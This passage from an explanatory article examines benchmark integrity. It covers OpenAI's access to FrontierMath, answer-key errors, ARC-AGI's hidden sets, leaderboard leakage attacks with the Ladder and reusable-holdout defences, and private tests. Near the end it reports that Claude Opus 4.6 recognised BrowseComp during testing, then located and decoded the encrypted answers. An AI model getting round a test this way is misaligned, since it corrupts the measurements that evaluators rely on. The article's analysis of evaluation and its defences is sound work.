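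A month later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

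Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's permission before it could disclose the company's role publicly, and OpenAI gave it only around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI could still tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and it acknowledged that it should have done so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI also said it should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership.

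The Decoder reports that only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. One contributor doubted that a written agreement would be much more reassuring, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had followed it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

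### Training on a test and steering by it

If OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems and their solutions, the model could have memorised answers. The verbal agreement prohibited such training. But a developer can also use a test to guide development without training on it, by keeping whichever methods raise the score.

Critics of the arrangement worried more about this second use. When Epoch AI scores a model after its release, the developer learns how well that model did. A developer with a private copy of the test, which OpenAI had and its rivals did not, can measure every experiment during development.

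Part of the gain from steering is luck, as with the private versions on Chatbot Arena. If a model solves a quarter of 180 problems, its score has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If a developer tried 27 equally good versions and their results were independent, the highest score would exceed that version's true rate by about 6 points on average. In practice, the versions would tend to solve the same problems, so the effect would be smaller.

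Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This statement goes further than the verbal agreement, but it covers only those two models. It is plausible for o3 because Epoch AI had introduced the benchmark only about six weeks before OpenAI announced the model, a much shorter gap than for later models.

### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%

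OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath and measured a score of about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). There are several innocent explanations for the gap between this score and the claimed 25%.

OpenAI may have used more computation. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who said in December that o3 could exceed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", or with a lot of computation for each problem. The model OpenAI released used less computation, and the company said it had tuned this version for speed. As with Llama 4, the published score came from a different model than the one people could use.

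OpenAI may also have used a better *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Tools can raise scores on this benchmark. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any run.

Finally, OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, but this difference can explain at most part of the gap between their scores. OpenAI's 25.2% corresponds to about 45 solved problems, while Epoch AI's 10% corresponds to 29. Even if all 29 were among the older 180, the released model would have scored only 16% on them.

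Epoch AI offers the same three possible reasons for the difference on o3-mini, a smaller model whose FrontierMath score OpenAI also measured itself.

These explanations can account for the gap without training on the test, but Epoch AI's result does not rule out such training. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems Epoch AI used, so they were not a holdout set.

Scores from different companies may also reflect different amounts of computation. Google's *AI co-mathematician*, a system that directs several AI agents, solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in 2026. Epoch AI typed in the problems itself, and Google's developers did not see them or watch the system work on them. But Epoch AI's standard test stops a model after a million tokens, while *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google set no limit on its system's computation.

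### What the held-out problems showed

Epoch AI later published separate results for held-out problems. By then, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237, which left 53 solutions secret. The Tier 4 holdout was stricter, because OpenAI had seen neither the statements nor the solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems. It had both for the other 28.

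The table compares the two groups. The figures for GPT-5 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count problems the model solved at least once in two runs.

| Model | Tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solution | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
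| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

A model that had memorised the solutions should do much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. In Tier 4, the opposite happened, and Epoch AI concluded after testing GPT-5.2 Pro that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro failed 21 of the 28 Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI had (third column), which would also be strange if the company had trained it heavily on them.

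A small advantage is much harder to rule out. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI notes that this difference is not statistically significant, but its standard error is about 7.5 points, so the true difference could be from -5 to 25 points.

The comparison also assumes that both groups of problems are equally hard, which may not be true in Tier 4. If it were, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the 20 held-out problems were probably easier or contained fewer errors. That could hide a benefit from having seen the other 28. A better test would use another company's model, such as one from Google or Anthropic, as a control. If the control showed the same gap, the difference would lie in the problems. If OpenAI's models did relatively better on the 28 than the control did, access would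 be the more likely cause.

These results also do not settle the question about o3, which is a different model.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had a serious error, such as an ambiguous statement, a wrong answer or a faulty checking program. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but used 10% as a cautious figure for the error rate.

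More faults emerged as models improved. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found that one Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader and another had a faulty statement. GPT-5.2 Pro deserved credit for both. A public sample problem also had a faulty statement. Several models correctly solved it as written, answering 281,718,171,540, but were marked wrong because their answer didn't match the key.

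Epoch AI then used AI to review the whole benchmark. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid. After people checked the results, Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
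| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". When a problem's answer is a twelve-digit number, one mistake in the author's calculation is enough to get every correct solution marked wrong.

The errors change the meaning of earlier results. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all the runs it had and found that models had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. GPT-5 solved 29% in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but the last 16 runs added only 1.5 points. GPT-5 then made another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems and solved none. Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% even with many more attempts. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and judged that another 20% were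 probably too hard for the models.

A wrong answer key would produce the same plateau, because a model will not match a wrong twelve-digit answer by chance, even after many attempts. The models had left 43% of the problems unsolved, and the audit later found errors in 43%. The two groups are probably not identical, since some sound problems were surely too hard, and a model can make the same mistake as a problem's author. But errors in the test, rather than the limits of the models' ability, probably explain much of the plateau.

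### Why scores rose but rankings barely changed

Scores were higher across the board on version 2, while the ranking of models stayed similar. This is what one would expect if the errors affected every model alike. If no model can get credit for a share *f* of the problems, and a model solves a share *a* of the others, its score is

$$s = (1-f)\,a$$

With *f* at 43%, two models that solve 87% and 70% of the sound problems would score about 50% and 40%. The errors lower both scores and shrink the gap from 17 points to 10, but the models' ranking stays the same. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 of version 1. If it got no credit for any of the faulty problems, it solved nearly nine in ten of the sound ones.

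The stable rankings are also some evidence that OpenAI had not trained its models on the answer key. A model trained on the key would have gained points on version 1 by repeating the key's wrong answers, then lost that advantage and dropped in the rankings when Epoch AI corrected the key.

GPT-5.5 had one of the larger reported increases, with its Tier 4 score rising from 35% on version 1 to 73% on version 2. Version 1 had 48 private Tier 4 problems and version 2 has 41, so the scores correspond to 17 and 30 solved problems. The table shows the most that the changes to the benchmark could explain of this increase, assuming that GPT-5.5 had failed every problem that Epoch AI later corrected or removed.

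| | Solved | Private problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 17 | 48 | 35% |
| After removing 7 failed problems | 17 | 41 | 41% |
| After also gaining all 12 corrected problems | 29 | 41 | 71% |
| Reported on version 2 | 30 | 41 | 73% |

The changes could therefore account for nearly the whole rise, but only if GPT-5.5 solved every corrected problem. A less extreme assumption is that it solved them at the same rate as the 29 unchanged problems, of which it had solved 17 (59%). It would then have solved about 7 of the 12 corrected problems, for an overall score of 59%. That would explain 23 of the 38 points and leave about six more solved problems unexplained.

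The corrected problems may have been easier than the rest, as they were in Humanity's Last Exam. Chance also affects scores. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but only four of those problems were the same in both. A change in the computation or tools available to GPT-5.5 could also explain some of the difference. The rise is not evidence that the model improved between the two tests.

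### Few people could look for the errors

Epoch AI first estimated the error rate at 7% and took 19 months to publish a corrected benchmark. Outsiders found problems with public tests much faster. FutureHouse published its audit of Humanity's Last Exam within six months of the exam's release, and other researchers could check MMLU's questions against their original sources. Researchers could check FrontierMath's private problems only if Epoch AI shared them, and its contract with OpenAI restricted sharing.

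Apart from Epoch AI, OpenAI was in the best position to notice the errors. A company with the solutions can compare them with its model's work and see whether the model or the answer key is wrong, while its rivals see only a low score. This gives it an advantage even if it never trains on the problems, because it knows better which failures are worth trying to fix.

But publishing all the problems would have let every developer train on them. Secrecy also complicates testing, because whoever runs the model receives the problems. For data security, Epoch AI ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's computers. Requests there failed so often that Epoch AI scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290.

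AI review eases the trade-off, since a small team can now check hundreds of problems without showing them to many people. It does not fully replace outside scrutiny, because a model that makes the same mistake as a problem's author will not flag it, and reviewers may accept a model's answer too readily, as with HLE-Verified. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to audit AI benchmarks (Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*).

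### Current scores, and tests that need less secrecy

When version 2 came out, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The model has solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

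OpenAI's access cannot explain a score that high. Version 2 should contain at least 13 of the 20 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had not seen, even if all seven removed problems came from that group. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of the unseen ones. The score also suggests that few serious errors remain in Tier 4, but it leaves almost no room to distinguish better models.

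Epoch AI has changed the terms of access for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems. According to the project's *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI offers the programs that check solutions to anyone for a fee and promises not to give any company exclusive access.

Another approach is to keep problems secret only until the test is over. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October 2026. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The project then published the problems, the human and AI solutions, and the graders' reports. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and a system built on it solved nine (First Proof (2026)). Anyone can now look for mistakes, but each round needs new problems and many expert graders. A score of 70% on ten problems also has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

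A benchmark of open problems doesn't need a secret answer key. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 public conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026, from a website that lists 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other systems solved none.

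There is no answer key to leak or to get wrong, but someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that 50 of the translations came from an existing Google project and that AI wrote the other 18, which may contain errors. If a translation is wrong, Lean can accept a proof of something other than what Erdős asked. But the statements are public, so any mathematician who knows Lean can check them.

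## ARC-AGI: how a secret test loses its value with use

ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. No AI company owns its hidden puzzles, whereas OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems and so could see most of them. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but gives donors no access to its hidden sets. Those sets still become less informative with use, because testing a company's model usually means sending the company the questions, and every score reveals a little about the answers. Developers can also practise on public puzzles of the same kind.

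### Grid puzzles in three sets

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. A very easy task, for example, might turn a grid with one red square into a grid with that square's whole row filled in red. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. Every task has its own rule, and the rules use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and inside versus outside. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks.

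ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder rules in the same format. It has a large public set, which anyone may use for training, and two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. Scores on one of these, the *private set*, determine the prizes in an annual contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that entries run on Kaggle's servers with no internet access, so they cannot send the tasks to anyone.

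Claude, Gemini and GPT can't enter this contest because their developers don't hand over the models. Testers have to send the questions to the companies instead. ARC Prize therefore tests these models on a *semi-private set* and requires each company to agree not to keep the data. It also turns off web search, since a query could reveal part of a puzzle to another company. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. A company that kept the tasks could have people solve them without the answer key, since an ARC-AGI-2 task takes a person about five minutes on average.

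In June 2026, Anthropic required customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its hidden tasks on those terms. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists scores for the model on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so the two organisations evidently found a solution.

ARC Prize also compares each model's scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a model may do better on those. If the gap between the two scores narrows over the years, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models can solve nearly all the tasks, as they now can.

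### How scores reveal the answers

A hidden set can also leak through its scores, even if nobody outside ever reads a question. To see how much, start with the harmless case, in which someone chooses *k* models in advance and tests each one on the same *n* items. Each score differs from the model's true accuracy because of sampling noise. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, none of the *k* scores is off by more than

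$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The maximum error grows slowly with the number of models, because that number appears only inside a logarithm. With 120 items and 95% confidence, the error is at most 12 points for one model and at most 23 points for any of 10,000 models.

The bound no longer holds if earlier scores influence what people submit next. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, describes an attack that exploits this. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a website reports the score of any list of answers. An attacker submits 400 lists of random answers and keeps the roughly 200 that score above 50%. These lists average only 51.3%. The attacker then answers each question the way most of the kept lists do.

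On a typical question, about 102.5 of the 200 lists have the right answer and 97.5 the wrong one. The number of right answers varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 7, so the majority is right on about 64% of the questions. The attacker knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions. In general, the expected score is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + 0.23\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

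with Φ as in the bar exam calculation. The approximation holds when *k* is much smaller than *n*.

| Submissions to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions | Largest error if chosen in advance (95% confidence) | Points gained by the voting attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 7 |
| 400 | 7.0 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 21 |
| 4,000 | 7.7 | 37 |

A developer who keeps every change that raises the score is doing a mild version of this without meaning to.

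The voting attack would fail on ARC-AGI because random answers would almost never score above zero. Even a three-by-three answer grid has a billion possible colourings. But a contestant could learn about the hidden puzzles in other ways, such as by submitting an entry that skips every puzzle with more than 20 rows. The fall in score would show how many of those puzzles the entry had been solving.

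ARC Prize limits how much people can learn this way. During the 2025 contest, the public standings showed scores on the semi-private set, while the prizes depended on the private one (ARC Prize). The 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries, or about ten each. Companies also get few scores. ARC Prize tells them in its policy not to treat its evaluations as a development tool, and its results page lists 38 releases between June and November 2026, with no more than seven from any one company. ARC Prize tests many of these at several settings, but companies can learn far less from even a few dozen scores than they could from the questions themselves.

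### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that gives participants less information about their scores. It shows a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the score to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again.

With a step of five points, the attacker's first random list would get a score of 50%. A later list would have to exceed 55% to change that score, and fewer than one random list in 1,000 does. The attacker would see "50%" nearly every time and could not tell which lists to keep.

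For *k* submissions on *n* items, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best reported score is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

even if participants use every earlier score to choose their next submission. The number of submissions is back inside a logarithm. In exchange, the error shrinks more slowly as the test grows. Halving it takes about eight times as many items, rather than four. The Ladder also hides small real improvements. A developer who raised a model's accuracy from 70% to 73% would see no change with a five-point step.

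Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a different method in *The reusable holdout*. A program compares a model's result on the developer's own data with its result on the hidden data. If the difference is below a threshold, the program returns the result on the developer's data, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden items. Otherwise, it returns the hidden result with random noise added.

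Suppose the threshold is two percentage points. A model that gets 80% on its developer's questions and 79% on the hidden ones receives a score of 80%. A model that has memorised its developer's questions might get 95% on those and 70% on the hidden ones, and would receive roughly 70%. Each score taken from the hidden questions uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget is gone, the testers need new hidden questions. A developer who rarely overfits can therefore request a very large number of scores.

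Dwork and colleagues tried this on simulated data in which the correct answers were random, so no method could do better than 50%. An analyst who repeatedly consulted an ordinary holdout set got a model that seemed more than 60% accurate. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

Both methods require testers to publish less precise scores, which people who compare models may not accept. ARC Prize, for example, reports ARC-AGI-3 scores to two decimal places.

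### Why Kaggle and ImageNet showed little overfitting

In practice, people who reuse a hidden set seem to overfit to it much less than the attack would suggest. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred Kaggle contests. Participants could see their scores on one hidden set throughout, while a second set determined the final ranking. Entries overfitted to the first set should have scored lower on the second, but the team found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

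ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for years to compare programs that recognise objects, mostly with the same test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same, and the newer, better models lost less than the older ones. If the drop came from overfitting through reuse of the test images, the newer models should have lost more, because researchers had chosen them after many more rounds of testing on those images.

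The new photographs were probably harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the way the team had matched the difficulty of the two sets. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

One reason for the small effect is that real models resemble each other. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet models share far more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. A high score by luck is therefore less likely among a thousand similar models than among a thousand unrelated ones. Another reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while the example above had only two possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved in 2019 that attacks through scores become weaker as the number of possible answers grows.

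These results are reassuring about ARC-AGI, whose puzzles have an enormous number of possible answers. But ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, over 400 times as many as ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. Kaggle participants also have a financial reason not to fit their entries to the public standings, because the prizes depend on a different set. An AI company lacks that reason, because it advertises its score on the same semi-private set that it has been tested on before.

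### Practising on puzzles of the same kind

The statistical results above concern errors in measuring a model's accuracy on one kind of item and do not show whether the model has practised on such items. If hidden puzzles closely resemble public ones, practice raises the score on both, so comparing the scores will not reveal the practice.

ARC-AGI is easy to practise on because a program can check the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduces the newest version, describes how a developer can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same format, train it on the reasoning behind the solutions that pass the check, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, few hidden tasks would need a rule unlike any the model had practised.

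The 2025 contest shows that this kind of practice works. The winning team, from the chip company NVIDIA, scored 24% on the private set with a small model of four billion parameters. The team trained the model on generated puzzles, and the system then trained it further on the examples provided with each new puzzle. NVIDIA credits the result to these two methods and careful engineering.

Chollet and colleagues believe the large commercial models have also been trained on ARC-AGI material, "accidentally or intentionally". Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the puzzles as grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those digits.

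This is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material and recognised the format. The model could have learned the format from the public tasks, which use the same colours and are widely available online, so this isn't evidence that it had seen any hidden puzzles. It also doesn't show how much the training helped, which Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure.

If a model has solved a million similar puzzles in practice, its score on the hidden set is still a fair estimate of how well it solves puzzles like these. But Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system learns something it has not prepared for, and the score is misleading as a measure of that. Practice also affected the GSM8K experiments, where older models lagged because they had had less of it.

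ARC-AGI-2 did not solve this problem. Its puzzles take more steps than those of ARC-AGI-1, and its makers tested it on more than 400 people to confirm that every task could be solved, but the format stayed the same. By December 2026, the best entry in the Kaggle contest had reached 91.25% on the private set, up from 24% a year earlier, and four teams had passed the 85% needed for the grand prize (Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*). Better open models and more practice on similar puzzles could each explain the rise, but leaked puzzles can't, because the entries ran offline on tasks that no company had received.

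### Games that differ from the public ones

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small computer games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and the player presses one of a few keys or selects a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the makers kept only games that at least two of them completed.

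The score rewards players who need few moves. If *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number the model used, the model's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a limit slightly above the human level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, since a player can sometimes finish the first by luck.

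ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. ARC Prize also deliberately gave the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less. Scores on the public games are worthless as evidence. To show this, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying recorded human moves.

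A scaffold can also contain knowledge of the games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds while seeing only three public games, then tried them on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 used one of these scaffolds on two games the researchers had not seen. Its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0% on the other. The scaffold therefore helped on at least one new game, although ARC Prize concludes that gains from such scaffolds do not carry over to unseen games.

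*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported 99% on the public games with two Claude models in a scaffold that writes out each game's rules as a program. At the time, the best verified score on the semi-private games was 7.78%, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol without such a scaffold. The gap doesn't show how far the scaffold was fitted to the public games, because the two scores came from different games and different software.

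When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. ARC Prize now reports two results for each model, one for each setup. The *Standard* setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The *Provider Adapter* setup also uses the developer's system for preserving the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

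| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in one setup and GPT-6.2 Astra in the other. Both setups use the same games, so keeping the games secret doesn't help settle which ranking is right. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard setup compares models under identical conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

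The Kaggle results make it less likely that a leak explains the rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months, even though ARC Prize had been sending these games to companies since March. Faisal reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56% on the private games with a system that ran offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the public standings using an open model from Alibaba on a single graphics card. Frieder did not train it on the test games. It tries a few actions at a time, writes down the rules it has confirmed or ruled out, and saves useful scripts for later.

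If a compressed open model can do this well on games it has never seen, the much stronger commercial models probably did not need leaked games to reach their scores. Their developers may still have trained them on similar generated games. ARC Prize regards GPT-6 Astra's result as real progress but not as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

ARC Prize's main long-term defence is to replace the test about once a year, before the hidden tasks have been shared too widely. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, according to Faisal. The new test is meant to measure whether models can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

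### Answers published in encrypted form

Some benchmark makers publish the whole test with the answers encrypted. OpenAI did this with BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of more than a thousand questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to confirm. Any developer can run the test, because the means to decode it are published too. The encryption only keeps readable answers out of search results and training data.

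That was enough when a model could only read web pages. Anthropic reported in 2026 that on a few BrowseComp questions, after long searches failed, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and then found and decoded the encrypted answers. Anthropic also found answers in plain text in research papers that had quoted BrowseComp questions as examples.

A few such cases among more than a thousand questions barely change the score. But an agent is most likely to look for the benchmark's answers when ordinary searching has failed, so the problem mostly threatens the hardest questions, which are the ones that distinguish the best models. Testers can block pages that hold the answers and check the agent's record for signs that it found them, but new copies keep appearing. Unlike contamination, this problem does not depend on the training data, so even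 a model released before the benchmark could find the answers if it had web access.

### The move to private tests

Many testers have responded by publishing less of their tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private tests in its index of model capabilities to 40%, to make it harder for AI companies to game the results. In October, the share rose to 60%, including tests for which only the answers are secret. Four tests account for 55 of those 60 points: FrontierCode, AA-Briefcase (office work), AA-Omniscience (the firm's own knowledge test), and CritPt (research-level physics).

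As with FrontierMath, outsiders can no longer look for mistakes in these tests, so that work falls to whoever holds the questions.

Artificial Analysis uses 40 of CritPt's 70 questions, having removed the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. This keeps the test difficult but, as with Humanity's Last Exam, also concentrates any faulty questions. If four of the 70 questions (6%) had wrong answer keys, all four would probably remain and make up 10% of the 40. The questions were revised before this version, so the real number may be zero. The best model scores 72%, so it fails the equivalent of about 11 questions, and a reader cannot tell whether those questions are too hard for the model or faulty.

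Outsiders can check a public sample of a secret test for errors and assume that the rest is of similar quality. For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis published some of the questions and adjusted the selection so that models score about the same on the public and private parts. But the more closely a sample resembles the hidden questions, the better it serves as practice material.

ARC-AGI-3 avoids that by making its public games unlike the hidden ones, so the public games are a poor guide to the quality of the rest. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which are harder. According to the paper that introduced the benchmark, the public games are easier than the hidden ones, but according to the current testing policy, they are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better. ARC Prize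 needs to know which set is harder to judge whether a gap between the two scores is a sign of leakage, but nobody outside can find out by playing both sets.
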